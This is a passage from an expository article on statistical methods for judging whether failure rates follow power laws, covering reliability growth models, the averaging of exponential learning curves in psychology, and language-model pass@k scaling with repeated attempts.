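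A floor is hard to estimate when all the measured failure rates are well above it. If the lowest measured rate is 1%, a floor of 0.1% barely changes the fit but greatly changes the forecast for x = 10,000. It helps to estimate the floor separately, for instance by having people check a sample of the remaining errors for grading mistakes.

### Comparing families that differ in flexibility

Analysts compare the families by BIC or by a similar score, AIC. If a family has m parameters and its best fit has likelihood L, then

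AIC = 2m − 2·ln L and BIC = m·ln n − 2·ln L,

and the lowest score wins. An additional parameter has to raise ln L by 1 to pay for itself under AIC and by half of ln n under BIC. For binomial data it isn't obvious what n means. With 10,000 trials spread over five settings, a floor has to raise ln L by 4.6 if n counts trials and by only 0.8 if it counts settings, so the choice can decide whether the floor stays in.

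The curve with the lowest score may still fit badly, so a good analyst also simulates counts from it and checks how often they stray as far from it as the real counts do. This check does the same job as the bootstrap for distributions. The choice of rival curves also needs thought, because most of the curves researchers try have no theory behind them. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls the choice of model classes typically ad hoc, although it notes that some researchers have argued for a theoretical basis for the power law.

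Some families of curves can take more shapes than others with the same number of parameters, so counting parameters isn't enough to compare them. The standard example comes from psychophysics, the study of how strong a physical stimulus feels. Stevens's function, y = a·x^b, is a power law, and Fechner's is y = a·ln(x + b). Both have two parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally. But when a is positive, Fechner's curve always bends downwards, while Stevens's bends downwards if b is between 0 and 1, is straight if b is 1, and bends upwards if b is above 1.

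Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's function, with random noise, and fitted both Fechner's and Stevens's functions to each sample. Grünwald reports in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that Stevens's function fitted better in 67% of the samples. So even if Stevens's function also fitted better in every sample generated from it, a better fit would multiply the odds in its favour by only 1.5.

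Pitt, Myung and Zhang (2002), in *Toward a Method of Selecting Among Computational Models of Cognition*, compared the two functions using a score that charges for flexibility itself. The score, called minimum description length or MDL, is

−ln L + (m/2)·ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

The integral runs over the family's parameter values θ. The matrix I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how easily one can use data to distinguish neighbouring parameter values, so the integral roughly counts the distinguishable patterns the family can produce. According to Hanson and Fu's summary in *Applications of MDL to Selected Families of Models*, goodness of fit alone overwhelmingly favoured Stevens's function whichever function had generated the data, while the full score favoured the function that had generated the data.

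One weakness of MDL is that its penalty can depend on the range allowed for a parameter. Hanson and Fu note that the integral for Stevens's function is infinite unless the range of b is limited, and that Pitt and colleagues chose 0 to 3. A wider range would have given a larger penalty. The formula is also strictly valid only for very large samples.

With more data, AIC and BIC are less likely to pick a model just because it is more flexible. In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues simulated two models of how people combine two cues, such as sight and sound. The models had equal numbers of parameters, but by their calculation the more flexible one could produce about 6,248 distinguishable patterns for each one that the simpler model could. When the simpler model had generated the data, AIC and BIC picked the flexible one 51% of the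 time with samples of 20, and 17% of the time with samples of 150. MDL never did, but with samples of 20 it picked the simpler model for 11% of the data sets that the flexible model had generated.

Analysts can run the same kind of simulation without calculating an integral. They simulate failure counts from each fitted family, using the settings and numbers of trials from their real data. They then fit every family to every simulated data set and record how often each one fits best. If the power law often fits best on data simulated from an exponential, then its fitting best on the real data is weak evidence for a power law.

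### The local slope and the range of x

The local slope of a curve is its steepness on a log-log plot at a given x. A power law has the same local slope at every x, while the slope of each alternative changes with x in a different way. The table gives the local slopes of the four curves from the opening example. Its last two rows are for a power law with exponent 1 and a floor of 0.1%, and for the curve 20/(x + 100), which has an offset.

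| Family | Local slope | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly curved line | rises with log x | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Weibull | κ·(x/s)^κ | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Exponential | λx | 0.3 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Power law with floor | b·(1 − c/y) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Power law with offset | b·x/(x + x₀) | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

In practice, analysts estimate the slope between neighbouring settings. The first four curves all have an average slope of 1 between x = 10 and x = 100 because they pass through the same two points, so analysts need a measurement between or beyond those points to detect a bend. The estimate is also less precise when the settings are close together. With 100 failures at each of two settings, the slope between them has a standard error of about 0.06 if x differs by a factor of ten, and about 0.2 if it differs by a factor of two.

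A wide range of x makes a gentle bend much easier to detect, because the gap between the bend and a straight line grows with the square of the range in log x. If the end points are a factor of ten apart, the slightly curved line differs from a straight line through them by at most 12%. The difference reaches 58% for a factor of a hundred and 2.8 times for a factor of a thousand. Sornette's rule of thumb for distributions, a factor of 100 to 1,000 on both axes, is therefore sensible for curves too. Spacing the settings evenly in log x spreads the evidence over the whole range.

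### Forecasting held-out data

The hardest test is to fit each family of curves on small values of x and score its forecasts on larger ones. Leaving out random settings from the middle of the range is a much easier test, because a curve can be accurate between the fitted points without having the right shape beyond them. The 2022 survey distinguishes the family that best fits the observed curve from the one that predicts best, and recommends the second for extrapolation.

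In the opening example, developers could fit the curves to the results at x = 10 and x = 100, then test at x = 1,000, where 3,000 trials are enough to distinguish the power law from the exponential. The power law predicts three failures in those trials, so if it is right, testers have only a 5% chance of seeing none. If the exponential is right, they have about one chance in 300 million of seeing any. But seeing no failures wouldn't rule out the Weibull, which predicts only 0.3.

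The power law predicts a failure rate of 0.1%, and the curved line predicts 0.04%. Testers need about 13,000 trials to tell the two apart. With that many, they have an 80% chance of rejecting the power law if the curved line is right, and a 5% chance of rejecting it if the power law is right. They would expect 13 failures under the power law and about five under the curved line.

Both calculations wrongly treat the forecasts as exact. Suppose the 10% and 1% rates each came from 1,000 trials. The rate at x = 100 is then based on ten failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the power law's forecast at x = 1,000 runs from 0.03% to 0.35%. That interval includes the curved line's 0.04%, so if the curved line is right, no number of trials at x = 1,000 could rule out the power law. With 10,000 trials at each of the two lower settings, the test becomes possible because the interval narrows to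 between 0.07% and 0.15%, which excludes 0.04%.

Power laws have often done well on forecasts. *The Shape of Learning Curves* describes a comparison of several families in which the power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) used held-out data because its records of repeated failures were too short to compare fits reliably. For each individual, it fitted a power law, an exponential and a straight line to all but the last of the times between successive failures, then used each fit to predict the last one. In all three data sets, the power law had the smallest error more often than either alternative. Predicting one more step from short records is an easy test, though, and gives little evidence about whether the power law holds when x is ten or a hundred times larger.

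### Duane's plots and Crow's model

Duane's *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964) reported that several quite different mechanical and electromechanical systems improved at very similar rates during development, and proposed using the pattern to predict progress. Reliability engineers still draw his plots, which show t/i against t for the i-th failure at time t, as NIST's *Duane plots* explains. The slope typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6, according to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*.

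These plots are cumulative, so neighbouring points aren't independent, just as on a plot of the share of failures above each size. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the count halfway through a test has a correlation of 0.71 with the final count. This correlation makes the line look smoother than the evidence warrants.

A cumulative plot can also show improvement long after improvement has stopped. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, considers a system with a short burst of early failures followed by a constant failure rate. Suppose it fails five times early on and then once every 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours it has failed about six times, or once every 167 hours. After 10,000 hours it has failed about 15 times, or once every 667 hours. The line between these two points has a slope of 0.60, at the top of NIST's typical range, although the system has not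 improved since its first few hours. Counting failures separately in intervals that don't overlap would show that the rate has stopped falling.

In the 1970s Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, turned Duane's pattern into a statistical model. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, explains that the cumulative number of failures follows Duane's pattern, but that Crow treats the failures as random events. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a page from the manual of a statistics program, gives their rate at time t as λβt^(β−1). If β is below 1, failures become rarer as the test goes on, and Duane's slope is 1 − β. A US military handbook adopted the model in 1981, though the latest edition, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), is for guidance only.

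A random model has a likelihood, so engineers no longer need a fitted line. For n failures at times tᵢ in a test of length T, the likelihood is the product of the rates at those times, multiplied by exp(−λT^β). Setting its derivatives to zero gives λT^β = n and

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ).

This is the maximum-likelihood formula for a power-law tail, with β in place of α − 1 and T/tᵢ in place of x/x_min. The formulas match because the testers watch one system continuously, instead of choosing settings, so the times of the failures form a distribution.

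That also makes a goodness-of-fit test possible. If Crow's model is right, the values (tᵢ/T)^β should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from that. When engineers know only how many failures fell in each interval, they use a chi-squared test on the counts. In the JMP manual, a goodness-of-fit test for a turbine engine design gives a p-value below 0.01, which is strong evidence against the model.

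As with the bootstrap, passing the test is only weak evidence when there are few failures. When β is below 1, the model's failure rate is infinite at the start of the test and falls towards zero if testing continues for ever, and neither is possible. The model also assumes smooth improvement, but engineers often install fixes in batches, which should make the rate drop suddenly. Its slope depends on when the clock starts, which is the offset problem again. Jaaskelainen (1982) found that if the failure rate falls by a constant ratio from one test to the next, the Duane plot is curved. He built exponential models on this basis and reported that they agreed well with practice.

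Even if the model is right, a small test leaves the slope uncertain. Suppose a test produces ten failures and an estimated β of 0.5, so that Duane's slope is also 0.5. The standard error is usually approximated as β divided by the square root of the number of failures, which here is about 0.16. At the estimated slope, making the system ten times as reliable takes 100 times as much testing. With a slope one standard error higher, it takes about 33 times as much, and with a slope one standard error lower, more than 800 times.

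## How can averaging produce a power law that no single case follows?

Most measured failure rates are averages over many problems, tasks or people. If these cases vary in difficulty, the average can follow a power law even though the failure rate on each case falls exponentially. More trials or a better-fitting curve won't reveal this, because the average really is a power law.

### Exponentials with different rates

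Suppose a system works on many problems, and a problem with rate r has a chance e^(−rt) of still being unsolved after t hours. The rate differs between problems, but it stays constant for each one however long the system has worked on it. The failure rate at time t is the share of problems still unsolved, which is the average of e^(−rt) over all of them:

y(t) = ∫ e^(−rt)·f(r) dr,

where f(r) is the density of the rates.

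Now let the rates follow a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities using a shape α and a scale θ. This α describes the mix of problems and is unrelated to the exponent α for failure sizes. The density is r^(α−1)·e^(−r/θ) / (Γ(α)·θ^α), where the denominator makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is αθ, and a small α puts many of the rates close to zero.

Multiplying the density by e^(−rt) turns e^(−r/θ) into e^(−r(1/θ + t)). That is the same function of r with a smaller scale, θ/(1 + θt). Since the integral of r^(α−1)·e^(−r/s) is Γ(α)·s^α for any scale s, the average is

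y(t) = (θ/(1 + θt))^α / θ^α = (1 + θt)^(−α).

When θt is much larger than 1, this is almost exactly (θt)^(−α), a power law with exponent α. Over the whole range it is a power law with an offset of 1/θ.

Murre and Chessa (2009), in *Spurious Power Laws of Learning and Forgetting*, applied this derivation to learning curves. They note that the result is standard in statistics but seems to be largely unknown in psychology. A longer 2011 paper, *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, adds that only a gamma distribution of rates gives exactly this curve, and that the average stays exponential only if all the rates are identical. This is because averaging e^(−rt) over r gives the Laplace transform of the distribution of r, and different distributions have different Laplace transforms.

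The table compares a gamma mix with two simpler ones. The gamma mix has α = 0.5 and θ = 2, so the mean rate starts at 1 and the failure rate is 1/√(1 + 2t). In the two-group mix, half the problems have rate 1 and half have rate 0.01. "Mean rate" is the average r of the problems still unsolved.

| Hours | All rates 1: unsolved | Gamma mix: unsolved | Gamma mix: mean rate | Two groups: unsolved | Two groups: mean rate |
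|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 58% | 0.33 | 68% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22% | 0.048 | 45% | 0.010 |
| 100 | effectively zero | 7.1% | 0.005 | 18% | 0.010 |
| 300 | effectively zero | 4.1% | 0.002 | 2.5% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 2.2% | 0.0005 | 0.002% | 0.010 |

No problem in the table gets harder over time. The system solves the easy ones first, so hard ones make up more and more of what is left, and the average solving rate falls. In the gamma mix, the rates of the remaining problems still follow a gamma distribution, with the same shape but a smaller scale, θ/(1 + θt). Their mean is αθ/(1 + θt), which falls roughly as 1/t.

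The two-group curve bends for the first few hours, while the easy group disappears. After that, only problems with rate 0.01 remain, and the curve is exponential. At 10 hours it lies above the gamma curve, but at 1,000 hours it is about a thousand times lower.

The average over any finite set of problems eventually decays exponentially, at the rate of its slowest member. Adding groups with rates spread between fast and slow can make the average resemble a power law for longer, up to about t = 1/(slowest rate). If some problems have a rate of zero, the curve levels off above zero instead. Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu's *Human learning* treats the choice between a power law and a few exponentials with different time scales as the central question about practice.

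The late part of the curve depends almost entirely on the problems with rates near zero. The 2011 paper compares three very different distributions of rates: a gamma with α = θ = 1, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. All three averages converge to 1/t because all three densities equal 1 at a rate of zero, and for large t the average is close to the density at zero divided by t. A power-law average can therefore tell us about how common very hard cases are, but very little about the rest.

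### What psychologists simulated and proved

Psychologists noticed the problem because they often drew conclusions about individuals from learning curves averaged over a group. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, trace the debate to the 1950s and credit Sidman's 1952 paper as the pioneering work. Sidman pointed out that an average of exponential curves need not be exponential.

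Estes showed in 1956 that an average of curves has the same form as the individual curves, with averaged parameters, if the second and higher derivatives of the curve with respect to its parameters are all zero. A straight line a + bx meets this condition. Erdfelder and colleagues give the example of Sternberg's law, under which the time people take to find an item in short-term memory rises linearly with the number of items there. The exponential e^(−rt) doesn't meet the condition, because its second derivative with respect to r is t²·e^(−rt), which isn't zero for t > 0.

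Estes also knew how to avoid this for exponentials, by taking the geometric mean of the curves. The geometric mean of n numbers is the exponential of the average of their logarithms. The logarithm of e^(−rt) is −rt, so the geometric mean of the curves is e^(−r̄t), where r̄ is the mean rate. This is exponential however much the rates differ. But the geometric mean doesn't measure the fraction of problems left unsolved. At 10 hours it is 0.6% for the two groups, while 45% of the problems are unsolved. It also can't be used when a measured score is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

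A 1997 study tested how much this matters for forgetting curves, which plot how much people remember against time. Each simulated experiment averaged the exponential curves of 20 people at 20 points in time, with rates that had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The power function fitted the average better than the exponential in only 5% of the experiments. This may be because the average was still close to an exponential. In the gamma formula, that mean and standard deviation give θ = 0.05, so θt reaches only 1 by t = 20.

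The effect was much larger when the simulations added random error to each score and ruled out scores below zero. The power function then fitted better up to 97% of the time, so noise near a floor can cause the same mistake as averaging. The study also reanalysed a published memory experiment by averaging over three successive trials, on which people forgot at very different speeds. With an ordinary average, the power function explained 99% of the variance and the exponential 92%. With a geometric mean, the exponential explained 99% and the power function 97%.

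Defenders of the power law replied the same year with curves for individual people, and reported that a power function also fit these much better than an exponential.

Myung, Kim and Pitt (2000), in *Toward an explanation of the power law artifact*, showed that the artifact arises only when the average is arithmetic, the curve is nonlinear and individuals differ. Suppose one person remembers 80% of a list after 2 hours and another remembers 40%. If both forget exponentially, they remember 41% and 3% after 8 hours, because e^(−8r) is the fourth power of e^(−2r). The average is 60% at 2 hours and 22% at 8 hours. An exponential fitted to the 2-hour average predicts 13% at 8 hours, while the power function t^(−b) fitted to the same point predicts 22%.

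Their method was geometric. On a plot of each person's score at 8 hours against their score at 2 hours, the points for people who forget exponentially all lie on a curve that bends upwards. The average of two different points on this curve lies above it, and so does the curve for the power function. If the curve were straight, or if both people had the same rate, the average would stay on it.

Brown and Heathcote (2003), in *Bias in exponential and power function fits due to noise*, objected that this analysis covers only curves with two points and one parameter, which are rare in experiments. They mainly addressed a related finding by Myung, Kim and Pitt that the one-parameter power function almost always fits pure noise better than the exponential does. This bias vanished once each function also had a parameter for its overall level, which is a good reason to fit the level rather than fix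 it. The gamma result involves no noise, so this bias doesn't affect it.

Real groups are finite, so Murre and Chessa simulated groups of up to about 40 learners and compared power and exponential fits by BIC. The power function had the better BIC more often as the groups grew, and less often when the experiment lasted 20 periods instead of 10. A likely reason is that a small group has a slowest learner, whose exponential dominates the average if the experiment runs long enough.

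We can also work backwards from an average curve to the individual rates that would produce it. According to the 2011 paper, an analysis of over 200 forgetting studies found that 1/(1 + t) described them best. If averaging produced that curve, the individual forgetting rates follow a gamma distribution with α = 1, in which the lowest rates are the most common, so many participants should have forgotten almost nothing. The paper describes this as plausible for short laboratory experiments, but only the individual records could confirm it.

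### Whether "artifact" is the right word

Psychologists called the averaged power law an artifact because they wanted to know how one person's memory works, but it is a real property of the population as a whole. If a company has 10,000 problems from the gamma mix, the power law correctly predicts that about 710 will be unsolved after 100 hours and about 220 after 1,000. A manager planning capacity can use these numbers without knowing that the power law is an average of exponentials.

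The same curve does not describe any single problem. Of the problems still unsolved after 100 hours, 32% will remain unsolved at 1,000 hours, so a problem picked at random from them has a 32% chance of remaining unsolved. But that chance is about 0.01% if the problem's own rate is 0.01 per hour, and 64% if its rate is 0.0005 per hour.

The difference also affects whether to restart work on a stuck problem. Restarting could bring back the faster early rate if work on each problem slows down, perhaps because early mistakes accumulate. It won't help if the average slows only because the problems differ, since the rate on the stuck problem was never falling.

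An averaged law holds only for the mix of problems that produced it. Suppose the system moves to new users whose problems have rates with the same mean of 1 but less variation, with α = 2 and θ = 0.5. After 100 hours 0.04% are unsolved, compared with 7.1% before, and the exponent has risen from 0.5 to 2, even though the system is no better at any given problem. A new version that solves every problem in the original mix twice as fast leaves the exponent at 0.5 and cuts the late failure rate by only 29%. An exponent estimated this way therefore reflects the test set at least as much as the system.

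This makes some AI forecasts fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the pass@k power law to differences between problems. Similarly, a mix of easy and hard tasks could make an agent's hazard rate seem to fall even when it is constant on each task.

Averaging also distorts cases that do follow power laws, and *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the analysis to them. If each case follows (1 + t)^(−b) and the exponents b have a gamma distribution, the derivation above applies with ln(1 + t) in place of t, so the average is (1 + θ·ln(1 + t))^(−α). This eventually falls more slowly than any power law.

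### Observing the same case more than once

If testers run each problem only once, no statistical test can tell whether the power law holds for each problem or only for the average. Problems that each follow an exponential, with rates that vary according to a gamma distribution, produce exactly the same distribution of results as identical problems that each follow (1 + θt)^(−α).

Running each problem twice distinguishes the gamma mix from a set of identical problems that each follow the power law. In the mix, the chance that two independent runs both fail to solve a problem within t hours is the average of e^(−2rt), or (1 + 2θt)^(−α). For identical problems, it is the square of the single-run failure rate. With α = 0.5 and θ = 2, 22% of single runs are still unsolved after 10 hours in both cases, but both runs fail on 15.6% of problems in the mix (about 31 of 200) and 4.8% if the problems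 are identical (about 10 of 200).

Double failures show that problems differ, but they don't show that each one follows an exponential. To show that, testers need to run the same problem enough times to fit it separately. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory in the sense of balance, fitted both curves to each person separately, and the power function's typical error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's. When the researchers fitted one curve of each kind to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible.

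Even one person's data may be a mixture. Murre and Chessa note that a student's average over easy and hard words can follow a power law even if the student learns each word exponentially. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, a sum of two exponentials and a power function with one added term had almost the same average AIC across four people's curves (−23.5 and −23.6). The power function did better for three of the people, but the exponentials did much better for the fourth. Measurements therefore have to be repeated at the level of the claim, so a claim about a single word requires testing that word many times.

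Fitting every case separately gives unreliable estimates when each case has only a few noisy results. Erdfelder and colleagues report that pooled analyses of simple models are quite accurate when individuals differ only a little, and can even be more accurate than separate fits when data are scarce. Hierarchical models are a compromise that estimates a rate for each case and the distribution of rates together, so that data from the other cases improve the estimates for cases with little data.

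Psychologists can't have someone learn the same list for the first time twice, but AI developers can run the same model on the same problem from the same starting point as often as their budget allows. The budget is most limiting for the hardest problems, which determine the tail. An estimate of a problem's solution rate based on ten solutions has a standard error of about 30%, and at a rate of 0.0005 per hour, ten solutions take about 20,000 hours of runs.

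## Does failure fall as a power law when an AI gets more attempts?

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each math and programming problem. They found that −log(pass@k), averaged over problems, falls roughly as a·k^(−b). When pass@k is close to 1, the failure rate approximately equals −log(pass@k), so it also falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

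### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The problems came from five benchmarks. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder ones. In MiniF2F-MATH, models write proofs that a computer can check. In CodeContests, they write programs that must pass hidden tests, and in SWE-bench Lite, they repair real software. The models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four benchmarks and 250 at each problem in SWE-bench Lite.

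If a model solves a problem in c of N attempts, the probability that a random set of k of those attempts contains no success is C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this probability over the problems gives the failure rate at k attempts. The formula applies only when k is at most N.

Models solved far more problems when they got more attempts. Google's small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250.

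Brown and colleagues fitted the curve exp(−a·k^(−b)) to pass@k by least squares, at 40 values of k spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The curve fitted most combinations of model and benchmark well. The clearest exception was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. The eight Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit.

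Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, whether or not anyone can tell which one. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues also picked one final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, and the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

One of the 128 GSM8K problems had a wrong official answer, and it was the only problem for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts. With that problem included, the model's failure rate does not fall below about 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

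### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially in k. With p = 1%, the failure rate falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with exponent 0.3, the same tenfold increase in attempts only halves the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how failure rates that fall exponentially on every problem could average out to a power law.

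Their answer is a version of the averaging argument that psychologists had worked out for learning curves. What they add is an exact condition on the hardest problems. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across problems, so that the failure rate at k is

∫ (1−p)^k · f(p) dp.

When k is large, almost all the problems that remain unsolved have p of about 1/k or less. For such small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero. Substituting z = pk turns the integral into

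C·k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−z) · z^(b−1) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions: if failure falls as k^(−b), then the density must behave like p^(b−1) near zero.

Under this condition, the share of problems with a success probability below x is proportional to x^b. If b = 0.3, half as many problems have a success probability below 1 in 1,000 as below 1 in 100. The exponent b therefore describes how quickly problems become rarer as they get harder for that model.

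The simplest case is a benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is then constant, so b = 1, and the integral is exactly

∫ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1).

The failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The first attempt on a problem succeeds with probability 1/2, but after 98 failures the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/100, because the problems still unsolved by then are mostly hard.

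### What the real attempts show

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. On each problem, −log(pass@k) fell exponentially with the number of attempts k, while the average across problems fell as a power law. The single-problem plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the estimate of pass@k uses only the number of successes c in N attempts. For k well below N, the estimated failure rate is therefore almost exactly (1−c/N)^k, regardless of the order of the successes. The better reason to expect an exponential is that Brown and colleagues drew the attempts independently, from the same model with the same prompt.

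The distribution of success rates across problems is the informative part of the check. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this distribution had a tail near zero like the one the theorem requires, and that a flexible three-parameter distribution fitted it well. They found the same pattern in records of repeated attempts to get past several AI models' safeguards.

The fitted exponents for the Pythia models rise steadily with size, from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the curves for models from one family have similar shapes but are shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, as if a better model needed a fixed fraction of the attempts a weaker one needs. An exact shift would change a but not the exponent b, so the curves can only be roughly the same shape.

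For the weakest models, the fitted exponent also provides little information about the hardest problems. With its fitted values (a = 8.0, b = 0.19), the smallest Pythia model still fails on about 74% of problems after 10,000 attempts. At that point −log(pass@k) is 1.3, far from the failure rate of about 0.74, which is falling with a local slope of only about 0.09. The theorem applies when failure is rare, and this model still fails on most problems.

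Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets much further on MATH. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalyses the 10,000 attempts per problem in *Monkey Business*, a public dataset from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. Combining the new figures for 16 and 1,000 attempts with the original ones for 100 and 10,000 gives the local slope from 16 to 10,000 attempts.

| Attempts k | Failure rate | −log(pass@k) | Slope since previous row |
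|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.1% | 0.40 | |
| 100 | 17.1% | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.070 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 0.65 |

The slope is steady from 16 to 1,000 attempts, as a power law requires, and then steepens. But the last row is based on two unsolved problems out of 128. A constant slope of 0.43 would have left about three, so the steepening could easily be chance. The data are compatible with a power law over the whole range, but the failure rate falls only about twentyfold, and a common rule of thumb is that the data should span a factor of at least 100 on both axes.

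Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks might have the kind of tail that produces a power law. Benchmark designers try to include problems of varying difficulty, and researchers are more likely to notice and report a striking pattern such as a power law. Neither conjecture gives much reason to expect the same exponent on problems that users bring.

### When to give up on a problem

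Exponents below 1 affect how best to use a fixed budget across many problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two strategies. One is to work on each problem until the model solves it, then start the next. The other is to work in rounds, attempting each unsolved problem once per round.

If b is below 1 and the power law continues without limit, the average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is infinite, because a few nearly impossible problems take up almost all the attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that if each problem is attempted until it is solved before the next is started, the number solved then grows only as t^b, where t is the total number of attempts. With b = 0.3, solving twice as many problems takes about ten times as many attempts. Cycling through the problems instead makes the number solved grow in proportion to t, as long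 as new problems keep coming. They also prove that cycling is the best policy for independent attempts, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

Switching to an untried problem helps because it is probably easier than one the model has already failed many times. A benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the average number of attempts needed to solve one is finite unless some are impossible, but the few hardest problems still use most of the attempts.

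### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Running 10,000 attempts on every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to predict pass@k from far fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues do this by fitting the distribution of success probabilities instead of the pass@k curve. The main difficulty is that a problem with no successes in 100 attempts might have a success probability of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. Their method divides the range of probabilities into bins, counts the problems in each, including the lowest, and chooses the distribution that makes those counts most probable. The shape of that distribution near zero determines the exponent.

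On the full set of real data, the new method and an ordinary log-log fit gave similar exponents for the Pythia models. On synthetic data, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller, which Schaeffer and colleagues equate to needing 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples. They generated the synthetic data from a known power law, so the smaller sample requirement applies when failures follow a power law, and this test can't be used to check whether they do.

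Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a group that includes Schaeffer, criticise both approaches. They list four faults in fitting a straight line to the logarithms:

- The points aren't independent, because the same attempts produce the estimate at every k.
- The points differ in precision, which ordinary least squares ignores.
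- Some data sets may not follow a power law at all.
- A power law that holds only at large k may be invisible at small k.

The last fault can cause a large error. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.02/k^0.2. The first term dominates at k = 1, where the rate is 82%, and at k = 10, where it is 9.3%. A straight log-log line through those two points forecasts 0.12% at k = 1,000. The true rate is 0.58%, almost five times the forecast, because the second term dominates by then.

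Their criticism of the binned method is that its bins distort the fit. When they drew success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, it put too many problems near zero. They propose fitting the counts directly, by assuming that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1). The probability of s successes in n attempts is then

C(n, s)·B(s+α, n−s+β)/B(α, β),

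where B is the beta function. Maximum likelihood picks α and β, and a problem with no successes needs no special treatment. The forecast failure rate is B(α, β+k)/B(α, β), which equals 1/(k+1) when α = β = 1 and falls as k^(−α) when k is large. A beta-binomial forecast therefore always ends in a power law, so a good fit at small k can't count as independent evidence for one.

Kazdan and colleagues also make more attempts on hard problems, because easy ones give almost no information about large k. In a simplified setting, they calculate that the ideal number of attempts on a problem with success probability p is proportional to √(p·(1−p)^(2k−1)). This peaks at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for k = 1,000 should concentrate on problems with p near 1 in 2,000. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so in practice their method keeps choosing whichever problem looks hardest so far.

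They scored the forecasts against 10,000 real held-out attempts per problem. The new method matched or beat the older ones in every case they tried. They couldn't isolate how much the extra attempts at hard problems contributed on real data, though those attempts helped a great deal in simulations with one very hard problem among easy ones.

The comparison with log-log fitting may overstate the new method's advantage. Kazdan and colleagues write the regression so that pass@k itself is a power of k, which eventually exceeds 100%. Brown and colleagues fitted exp(−a·k^(−b)), which can't exceed 100%. If the code follows the formula as written, the regression was a weaker baseline than the method people had been using.

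### What n attempts per problem cannot settle

Singh and Singh asked how much one could learn about failure rates at k > n attempts from a test with n attempts per problem, even with unlimited problems.

With one attempt per problem, testers learn only the average success rate. If it is 50%, the model might have a 50% chance of solving each problem, in which case ten attempts would leave about 0.1% unsolved. Or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the others, so 50% would remain unsolved. Testing a million more problems once each would not distinguish these cases.

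A second attempt at each problem shows how often both succeed, which gives the average of p². In general, n attempts give the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The failure rate at k attempts is the average of (1−p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k, so the test provides all the averages needed only when k ≤ n. Singh and Singh prove that for every k > n, some pair of difficulty distributions produces identical results with n attempts but different failure rates at k. Testing more problems makes the known averages more precise, but only more attempts per problem add new ones.

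The proof assumes that testers draw problems at random from a large population and look at the overall distribution of success counts. It also has exceptions. For example, if the results for n = 2 show that the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, then p doesn't vary between problems and the whole curve is exponential.

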